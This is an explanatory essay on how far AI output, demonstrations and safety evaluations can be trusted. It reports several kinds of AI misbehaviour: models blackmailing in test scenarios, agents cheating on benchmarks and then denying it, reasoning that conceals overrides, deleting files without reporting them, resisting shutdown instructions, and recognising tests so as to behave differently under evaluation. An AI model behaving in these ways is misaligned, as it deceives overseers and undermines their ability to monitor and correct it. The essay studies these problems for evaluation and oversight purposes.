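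Scientists have the same problem when they use AI they can't interpret. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) notes that, on the usual account, scientists who can't check one another's work need to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held to account. Hardwig's 99 physicists could at least ask the colleague who produced a number to defend it.

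### Sincerity and new kinds of testimony

Some philosophers prefer to put AI output in a new category. In a 2023 talk to the University of Oxford's Metaphysics and Epistemology Group, Fricker called chatbot output "fake testimony" because it imitates an act of communication that isn't taking place. She had earlier written that a traveller who discovers that an airport announcement is automated still has good reason to believe the departure time, because the announcement relays something known. The agent's denial that it cheated may have no such backing, since it's possible that nobody knows whether it did.

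Freiman and Miller call a machine's output "quasi-testimony" if designers built the machine to produce output that feels like testimony to the listener and follows a standard similar to the one for a human speaker in the same context. The agent's report resembles one from a human contractor, who would have to mention any shortcut. Before treating the report as quasi-testimony, the safety team would want to know whether the developer trained the agent to meet that standard, and how well the training worked.

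A human contractor might also be lying, but it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to lie. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine that prints something that doesn't match its internal state has only broken down, because it can't decide to say what it doesn't believe. Philip Nickel replied that a machine's speech is insincere if its designer knows it should be truthful and deliberately programs it not to be. Freiman and Miller give the example of a call centre recording that tells callers they are third in line, when its designers chose that number to stop them hanging up.

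Neither account quite fits when a trained model falsely says "I did not cheat." Probably no designer chose the sentence, and the model may be working normally if its training rewarded reports that users like to read. A researcher could define insincerity as a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* uses a similar measure, counting runs in which the reasoning recognised the conflict with the specification but the report hid it or left it out. But such a mismatch shows insincerity only if the written reasoning is a good guide to what happens inside the model.

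*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions that a machine's statement about itself must meet to be evidence for what it reports, and neither requires judging whether the machine is sincere. The statement must be about the machine that produced it, and it must depend on the state it reports. Šekrst studied what small language models write about their own consciousness. The standard denial was almost absent from the vast body of text used in the first phase of training, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose for a later phase. A model that denies being conscious may therefore be reproducing its training, and Šekrst concludes that such denials are no better as evidence than trained claims of consciousness. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading systems, so the results may not carry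 over to those systems.

The statement "I did not cheat" could fail the first condition if one agent did the work and another wrote the report. It fails the second if the model would have written the same sentence whether or not it had cheated, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. Unlike a claim about consciousness, this statement can be tested, because the team can compare a few hundred such statements with the records.

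Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help anyone decide what to believe. Bell criticizes Freiman's later term "AI-testimony", which covers only output that reaches people without a human directly involved. If a student generates several essays with AI and hands one in, the essay might not count as AI-testimony because she chose it, though her professor could learn the same things from it either way. Bell suggests reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, except where the differences between them matter. This works for track records, which mean much the same thing for both. It helps less when an AI system denies wrongdoing, because Bell lists sincerity among the human properties that have no counterpart in AI.

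### Artificial authorities

According to Bell, Rico Hauswald thinks an AI system can be an epistemic authority, which he defines as anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that it should settle what a person believes. Bell objects that tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are.

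In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems are authorities and asks how far people should defer to them. Lange prefers to count a system's verdict as one strong reason among others. A rival view, preemptionism, is that users should replace their own reasons with the verdict, because mixing in a less reliable person's judgement will only lower accuracy.

Preemptionism and weighing both judgements often lead to the same belief. Suppose an AI system is right 95 percent of the time about whether a piece of code is safe, an engineer is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree about code that was initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Under preemptionism, the engineer adopts the system's answer with 95 percent confidence. If she weighs both judgements, the odds in the system's favour are 19/1 divided by 7/3, or about 8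 to 1, so she adopts the same answer with 89 percent confidence. But if she had four independent reasons to disagree, each as reliable as her own judgement, weighing the evidence would lead her to reject the system's answer, while under preemptionism she would still adopt it.

Lange says users should withhold or reconsider deference when a question falls outside the area where people have validated the system, when it shows bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence it probably didn't consider. At least the first condition applies to the agent's denial unless someone has tested its reports about itself. The agent may know more about the code than anyone on the safety team, but that doesn't make it a suitable auditor of its own conduct.

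### What written reasoning shows

Instead of the final report, the team might examine the reasoning that the agent wrote as it worked, known as its chain of thought. This text reads like someone thinking aloud, but it may not record what caused the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written reasoning. If the information reaches the answer directly instead, the text can be plausible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

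*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes checking a step in a model's reasoning by replacing it with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, that step played no part in producing it. Other researchers plant a hint, such as a note suggesting one of the answers to a multiple-choice question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20 percent.

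Models also write misleading reasoning when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", so at least one of its two chains of reasoning must support a false answer. The 2026 paper also tests explanations by experiment, and it reports further cases in which the reasoning gave the wrong cause or left out an important part of the decision.

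A model's silence about what it did may affect a reader differently from a false explanation. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), older models were instructed to stay faithful to source documents but sometimes overrode them. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Claude Sonnet's reasoning typically argued that the source was misinformation. That explanation looks more responsible, and a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction couldn't know that the model had departed from it.

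Written reasoning is still worth reading, because an admission of cheating in it is strong evidence. In 34 percent of the cheating runs in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the agent's reasoning described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. If the same words appeared in 1 percent of honest runs, an admission would be 34 times as likely in a cheating run as in an honest one. If one run in eight involved cheating, an admission would raise the probability of cheating from 12.5 to 83 percent. Finding no admission would lower it only from 12.5 to about 9 percent, because about two-thirds of the cheating runs contain none.

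A model's written reasoning is probably more informative about some kinds of cheating than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A scheme with many steps would therefore be more likely to show up in the reasoning than copying a single expected answer into the code.

### Who answers for an error, and what they should publish

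Suppose the company announces that its agent cheated in none of 1,000 runs, and outsiders later find that it cheated in 60. The safety team can say that the agent reported no cheating. Sparrow and Flenady would call that an excuse, because it gives no reason for trusting the agent's reports. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who hand work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes, though they may share responsibility with the AI's designers.

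We could divide responsibility as in the example of Sam's thermometer. The developer should answer for publishing a false error rate, while the safety team should answer if the rate was correct but the team applied it to a very different kind of task. Sparrow and Flenady add that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they had no means of checking. A company that asks an employee to sign off on an agent's report should therefore give her the records and enough time to read them.

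Courts already hold people to account for what AI writes. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against political deepfakes, a federal judge excluded an expert's declaration in January 2025 because it cited articles that an AI model had invented. *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises lawyers to check their experts' statements before filing them. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes disputes over suspected deepfakes from cases in which everyone agrees that AI produced the evidence. In the second kind of case, proving where the evidence came from doesn't establish that it is accurate.

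Whether AI output is treated as testimony or as an instrument reading, anyone who publishes a finding made with AI should name a person who will defend it and explain how they checked it. Readers also need the model's version, its instructions, its error rate on similar tasks, and how the researchers measured that rate. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, would add a statement of the output's limits, a link from each claim to its evidence, and a way for users to challenge the output. They point out that citations alone are not enough, because readers must be able to see whether a source supports the particular claim. If an AI agent reports "I did not cheat", for example, that means publishing the commands it ran and the code it changed. The same applies when investigators use a second AI system to read the records of an incident.

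Sometimes a company can't publish the records because they contain customers' data or describe a security hole. It can instead show them to an outside examiner, who vouches for the finding. The public would then be relying on a human expert again, and could ask about her interests and track record.

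## What does a demonstration of AI behaviour show?

A company that can't publish its records can still let people watch a demonstration. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, and the public would not take its experts' word that the flasks were safe. In 1984 the board therefore drove a diesel train head-on into a flask at 100 miles per hour. The flask held, and millions of people saw the crash on television. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that anyone who still had doubts was "not going to be convinced by anything".

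The sociologist Harry Collins used this case in 1988 to distinguish experiments from displays. The outcome of an experiment is uncertain, whereas the organisers of a display arrange the outcome beforehand. The board probably wouldn't have invited the cameras if its engineers had thought the flask might burst. The crash was real, but the board had chosen the train, the flask and how they would collide. Viewers learned that one flask could survive one collision, but not whether it would survive a fall from a viaduct or a long fire.

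Displays persuade people partly because most viewers are far from the work. Collins told Physics Today that the further people are from a piece of science, the more "decisively perfect—or wrong" it looks to them. An engineer watching the crash might wonder about the angle of impact, but most other people see a wrecked locomotive and an intact flask and consider the question settled.

Demonstrations of AI usually reach the public as short videos, screenshots or extracts from transcripts of what an agent did. Many start as experiments. A researcher tries something without knowing what will happen, gets a surprising result, and turns the experiment into a display by choosing that run to publish.

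### What one clip can prove

A video clip might show an AI agent, told to tidy a folder, emailing a file of passwords to a stranger. Viewers might conclude that agents can do this, that they often do it, or that the agent on their own office computer will do it. If the clip is genuine, it proves only that an agent can do this.

Suppose the agent does this in 1 percent of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that nothing happens in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Someone who tries 300 times therefore has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one clip. The chance of getting one depends on the number of attempts as well as on how common the behaviour is:

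| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of a clip in 1 run | In 30 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of runs | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% of runs | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% of runs | 10% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Suppose a researcher shows a clip of an agent leaking a password. If the researcher tried only once, the clip is 50 times as likely with an agent that leaks passwords in half of its runs as with one that leaks them in 1 percent. If the researcher tried 300 times and needed only one leak to produce a clip, it is only about 1.05 times as likely with the first agent, so it barely helps anyone choose between the two rates.

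The same thing can happen without a persistent researcher. If 300 people each run the agent once, and the only one who sees it leak passwords posts a clip, viewers get the same misleading impression. Nobody has hidden anything, and the person who posted the clip doesn't know how many others saw nothing.

Rare behaviour can still matter. A thief who can run an agent thousands of times may need it to break into a bank only once, and a mathematician needs only one correct proof. In such cases, the number of attempts mainly affects the cost. The number matters much more for claims about what an ordinary user should expect.

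### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google released a video of its new model, Gemini, which had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC reported on it. In the video, a person talks and shows the model various objects, and the model seems to watch, listen and reply in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google's staff had actually shown the model still images and typed their questions.

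In one scene, the model works out what a rubber duck is made of after the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. In fact, the staff gave the model a photograph of the duck and told it in writing that the duck squeaked. In another scene, the model seems to invent a game in which the player guesses countries from clues, but the staff had written the rules and given it examples of a right and a wrong guess.

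Google published the stills and prompts behind the video on the day it was released, in a blog post titled *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). For a trick with a ball under three cups, staff told the model where the ball was and showed it two worked examples before asking about a third swap. Chen wrote that the model would not always get this right and sometimes failed when two empty cups were swapped. Few viewers probably compared the post with the video. The story spread after a Bloomberg columnist noticed the differences between them and Google confirmed them.

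Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, defended the video at a conference (Fortune, 2023). "The video is completely real," she said, arguing that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had only shortened parts of it. But viewers had formed a false belief about what the model was responding to, and they could hold that belief even if every reply was authentic.

The technology site The Decoder (2023) concluded that Gemini had the abilities that such a conversation would need. This seems fair if it means that the model could reason about a series of pictures with some written help. The video did not show that Gemini could follow live speech and movement. An unedited clip can usually establish that a behaviour is possible, but the editing weakened even that claim.

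### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them online. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

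Sellke described the result accurately, but Weil did not. Bloom called Weil's announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that Bloom's site lists a problem as open if he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted his post. The Decoder misquoted Bloom as writing "misinterpretation", which sounds like a more innocent error.

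Some people then drew too strong a conclusion in the other direction. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated the mistake as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But an executive can misread a literature search whether or not models are close to making discoveries, so his mistake was poor evidence about the models' limits.

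AI models were soon solving Erdős problems that nobody had solved before. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, repeated OpenAI's mistake. On Christmas Day 2025 they announced that a model had solved Problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points on a plane.

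Anyone who claims to have solved an open problem is claiming both that the proof is correct and that it is new. Barreto used a second AI tool, Aristotle, to certify that the proof for Problem 728 was logically valid. That kind of check can't show whether someone has already published another proof, so somebody also has to search the literature. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Its model had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so announcing all 13 as discoveries would have been wrong in nine cases.

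### Who was speaking on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its posts included claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and the scriptures of a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI would escape human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was also impressed, and shared a post calling for private spaces where bots could talk without humans watching. Business Today (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* later traced that post to a human pretending to be a bot.

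Moltbook made it easy for people to pose as AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers got into the site's database within minutes. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Outsiders could even edit agents' posts. These findings show that anyone could have faked a post, but they don't show which posts were fake.

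In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting on their own and which were being prompted by people. The software behind most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a ratio of about 0.1. If someone prompts the agent three times in quick succession and then stops for the night, the ratio can exceed 1.5. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15 percent as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 55 percent as human-influenced (above 1), with the rest in between. Li also examined six viral themes and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

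The timing of an agent's posts is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks. An unreliable server could make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and a person could schedule advertisements to appear every four hours. Li looked for support in the posts' content and the owners' profiles, but found no significant relationship between either and the timing. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, which should have affected autonomous and human-operated agents differently. But Li says in one passage that human-operated agents returned first, because every agent needed someone to log it in again, and in another that autonomous agents returned first, because they didn't need anyone to log them in.

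Edward Tian, founder of GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, said in the company's investigation that Moltbook was mostly AI-generated, though a small amount of human writing could have an outsized effect. This finding is compatible with the previous one, though the two sound opposed, because an AI may write a post after a person has told it what to write about. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, described this kind of post to Fortune (2026) as "some kind of middle thing". Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s stronger judgement that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy".

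There is good evidence that people shaped much of what went viral, but how much they shaped the rest is uncertain. Selective sharing also made the site look stranger than it was. Li found hostility to humanity in only 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown, but that is still about 430 in every 100,000, more than enough for journalists to screenshot.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published tests in which an AI model blackmailed an employee of a fictional company. The model was playing an assistant with a goal to pursue for the company. It learned from an email that the employee, who might get in its way, was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair.

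Someone who hears only that an AI blackmailed an employee could easily think that this happened in a real office, or that the model usually behaved this way. Anthropic's supplementary materials contained the details needed to avoid that mistake, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to them. The scenario's designers had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, put the model under strong pressure, and made other choices that encouraged blackmail.

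Such a test measures how often a model resorts to blackmail in the scenario, but not how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. Without knowing the latter, even a very high rate of blackmail in the test is little help in estimating how often it would happen in ordinary use. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 80 percent of runs, and one in ten million ordinary sessions resembles the scenario closely enough to produce blackmail at the same rate. A typical user would almost certainly never see it, but a billion sessions would produce about 80 cases. If one session in ten thousand resembled the scenario, there would be about 80,000 cases.

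### Are contrived scenarios useful?

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming" in general, not just the blackmail tests. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The group compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers recorded impressive moments like this one without asking how often they would occur by chance.

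The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about teaching sign language to chimpanzees, and had one of his own, Nim. He then recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues found a similar reliance on anecdote in retellings of a story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model supposedly pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. The retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

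They also complained that frightening stories can make ordinary results look sinister. In some experiments, researchers told a model both to complete a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes kept going. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way after learning that another was better, but that would alarm no one. Researchers would have to run both versions and compare them to find out whether shutdown itself affects the model's behaviour.

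Counting how often a behaviour occurs across repeated runs answers part of this criticism. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 percent of one set of chess games. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that the model often cheated, but objected that the researchers' definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which may have been bad moves.

Defenders of contrived scenarios can reply that they only need to show that a behaviour is possible. Researchers who reported that a model had lied to its manager about insider trading said they were offering an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely such lies were. This kind of proof gives other researchers a behaviour to test for that they might not otherwise have thought of. After one case of blackmail, for example, they can give the model an honest way to reach its goal, reduce the pressure,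 and count how often it still makes threats.

Summerfield and colleagues accepted that anecdotes can draw attention to possible dangers, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish early because AI changes so fast. But they thought a model was much less dangerous if it schemed only when told to, since people could then control it through their instructions. This seems too reassuring, because criminals could instruct it too, and a manager could write "at all costs" in an agent's instructions without imagining what it might do. Experiments in which models follow such instructions are therefore relevant to real risks, even if the models have no hidden goals.

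The two sides also differ over whether people should accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues said they should not, because researchers who let the stakes influence how they read the evidence are prone to groupthink. But a legislator can act on weak evidence without pretending that it is strong. In the earlier arithmetic, a greater harm lowers the probability needed to justify action but does not change how probable the harm is. One contrived case of blackmail might therefore justify paying for more tests.

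### What a demonstration should disclose

People who publish a demonstration should say how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and how they chose the run they show. A Google DeepMind team gave both numbers in May 2026, when it announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine. That is a success rate of about 2.5 percent. If the team had published only its best proof, readers could not have told whether the agent solved one problem in three or one in three hundred.

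Viewers also need the model's version, its full instructions and an account of everything people did to help, including any editing. If the scenario is fictional, its authors should say which alternatives they closed off and what happened when they changed the details. Summerfield and colleagues praised another Anthropic study for doing this well. The study compared how a model behaved when it had been led to expect retraining and when it had not, so readers could see the effect of that expectation. Systematic tests can show more than a single demonstration, though they too have problems if a model recognises that it is being tested.

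The most important details should appear in the clip or its caption, because most viewers won't look anywhere else. Robot makers often leave them out. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website about AI, looked at ten makers' videos on 28 October 2026. Three had a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, one had partial labels, and five had no label. The site could not check the tenth. Even a clear label is only the maker's claim, but it gives outsiders something definite to check.

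A useful caption can be short. A demonstration in which an agent emailed passwords to a stranger could be captioned: "This happened in 4 of 300 runs. We told the agent to finish the task no matter what, and we left the stranger's address in the folder. Nothing shown here has been edited, and the full transcript is online."

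## What does a safety test show if the model can recognise it?

To find out how often an agent leaks passwords, researchers use an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. They give the model many tasks, score the results and publish a number, such as the share of runs in which it broke the rules. That number can mislead if the model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better than usual, or hide a dangerous ability by doing worse than it could.

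### How a test becomes a number

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited estimate of how long a task each model can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. METR collects coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, gives the model instructions and tools, and records how consistently it succeeds. It uses the results to calculate the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon.

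METR does this by fitting a curve to the results. If a model's horizon is *h* hours, the curve gives its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

A larger β means success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 10 hours, the model completes 91 percent of one-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and 20 percent of 40-hour tasks.

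Most evaluations go through similar steps, and many end in a simple percentage. Each step can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

| Step | How it can hide danger | How it can exaggerate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | The tasks leave out situations in which the model misbehaves | The tasks tempt the model more than ordinary work would |
| Prompts and tools | Poor instructions or tools hold the model back | Testers switch off safeguards that users would face |
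| Number of attempts | Testers try once, though a criminal could try a thousand times | Testers present the worst of many runs as typical |
| Scoring | The scorer misses subtle misbehaviour | The scorer mistakes errors for misbehaviour, or cheating for skill |
| Reporting | A company publishes only reassuring results | A headline leaves out how contrived the test was |

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A few results can therefore change the estimate for a strong model a lot.

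Companies can sometimes block publication even when outsiders do the testing. METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June evaluation of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but redacted nothing. Readers see only the reviews that companies allow, so they can't tell whether a company has blocked others.

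### Cheating on tests

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
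| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

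METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, so the outside evaluation depended partly on trusting the developer.

Cheating had mattered less in earlier tests. In late 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old logs and found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests. On 5 of 498 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code that passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the fault. Counting these as failures would lower its score by about one percentage point. In a security test, GPT-4o had to bring down a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead.

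METR and CAISI used different tests, so their results don't establish that cheating is increasing. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but more capable models didn't consistently try more often. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert in AISI's own systems.

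The startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives each of 20 models an average rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it, much like the agent in the hospital example.

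OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model could average 4.1 percent by cheating nearly every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24, or by cheating occasionally in all of them, and a company choosing an agent would want to know which pattern it shows. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

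The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. Opus 5.5 never cheated in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, but it cheated in about 30 percent of runs on an unfinished benchmark that the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 cheated only about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on that benchmark, though Gray Swan gave the two models the same score.

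### AI judges

People can't read thousands of transcripts, so evaluators commonly have another AI model, called a judge, score them. Even a small error rate in the judge can distort the results when the behaviour being tested for is rare.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to search real coding sessions for misbehaviour. One judge found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their work in 1.9 percent of 4,990 public sessions, or about 95 sessions. If it had wrongly flagged 1 percent of the sessions without such a case, about 50 of those 95 would have been false alarms. Zhang's team therefore wrote the judge's instructions mainly to avoid false reports of severe cases.

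Missed cases are harder to count. AISI estimated how many its judge missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had already found, but the judge may overlook the same kinds of cheating that people do. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 5,000 runs. Researchers can find the false alarms by checking those 100. If they also read 100 of the other 4,900 runs, chosen at random, and find one case of cheating, that suggests the judge missed about 49 in total, though the estimate is very uncertain because the sample is small.

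AI judges can also be biased towards particular models. They tend to prefer longer answers and text that resembles their own. In one study, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade answers from five of the company's models, including itself. Even without favouritism, a judge may recognise misbehaviour more easily in some models than in others. If two models each cheat in 10 percent of runs, and the judge catches 90 percent of one model's cheating and half of the other's, their measured cheating rates will be 9 and 5 percent. Using judges from several developers would help show whether a ranking depends on the judge.

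Human reviewers make mistakes too. Fable 5.2's explanations seemed honest to peralice on a quick reading, so peralice thought a judge had wrongly accused the model of cheating. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code and that the judge was right.

### How much a pass can tell

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is unsafe, and that 95 percent of safe models and 30 percent of unsafe ones pass her test. Among 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe and 760 of those would pass. Of the 200 unsafe models, 60 would pass. So 60 of the 820 models that pass would be unsafe, and a pass should lower her estimate from 20 to about 7 percent.

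Now suppose unsafe models recognise the test 90 percent of the time and always pass when they do. Of the 200 unsafe models, 180 recognise the test and pass, and 6 of the other 20 pass anyway. Of the 946 models that pass, 186 are unsafe, or 19.7 percent. The regulator has learned almost nothing from the test, even though safe models pass as often as before.

A failure also becomes less informative. Without recognition, 140 unsafe models and 40 safe ones fail, so a failure raises the probability that a model is unsafe to 78 percent. With 90 percent recognition, 14 unsafe models and the same 40 safe ones fail, so a failure raises the probability to only 26 percent.

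| Share of tests that unsafe models recognise | Probability that a model is unsafe after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 78% |
| 50% | 15% | 64% |
| 90% | 20% | 26% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

In the last row, unsafe models never fail, so a pass is a slightly bad sign. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving openly, since this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

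These calculations assume that unsafe models always pass a test they recognise. If a model recognises a test but behaves as it otherwise would, the test is no less informative. The regulator therefore needs to know how often models recognise tests and how much this changes their behaviour.

### How often models notice, and what they do about it

Leading models often recognise when they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that this awareness had risen from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in some experimental models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on pre-release tests of models. In one, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report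 on the findings, gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

The 96 percent figure doesn't mean that the regulator should ignore 96 percent of the model's passes. A model can suspect that it is in a test and then decide that it isn't, or carry on as usual. It might also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, and then the suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart. But counts based on written reasoning miss any recognition that a model doesn't write down. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Models that can solve harder problems without writing can probably also recognise more tests without writing that down.

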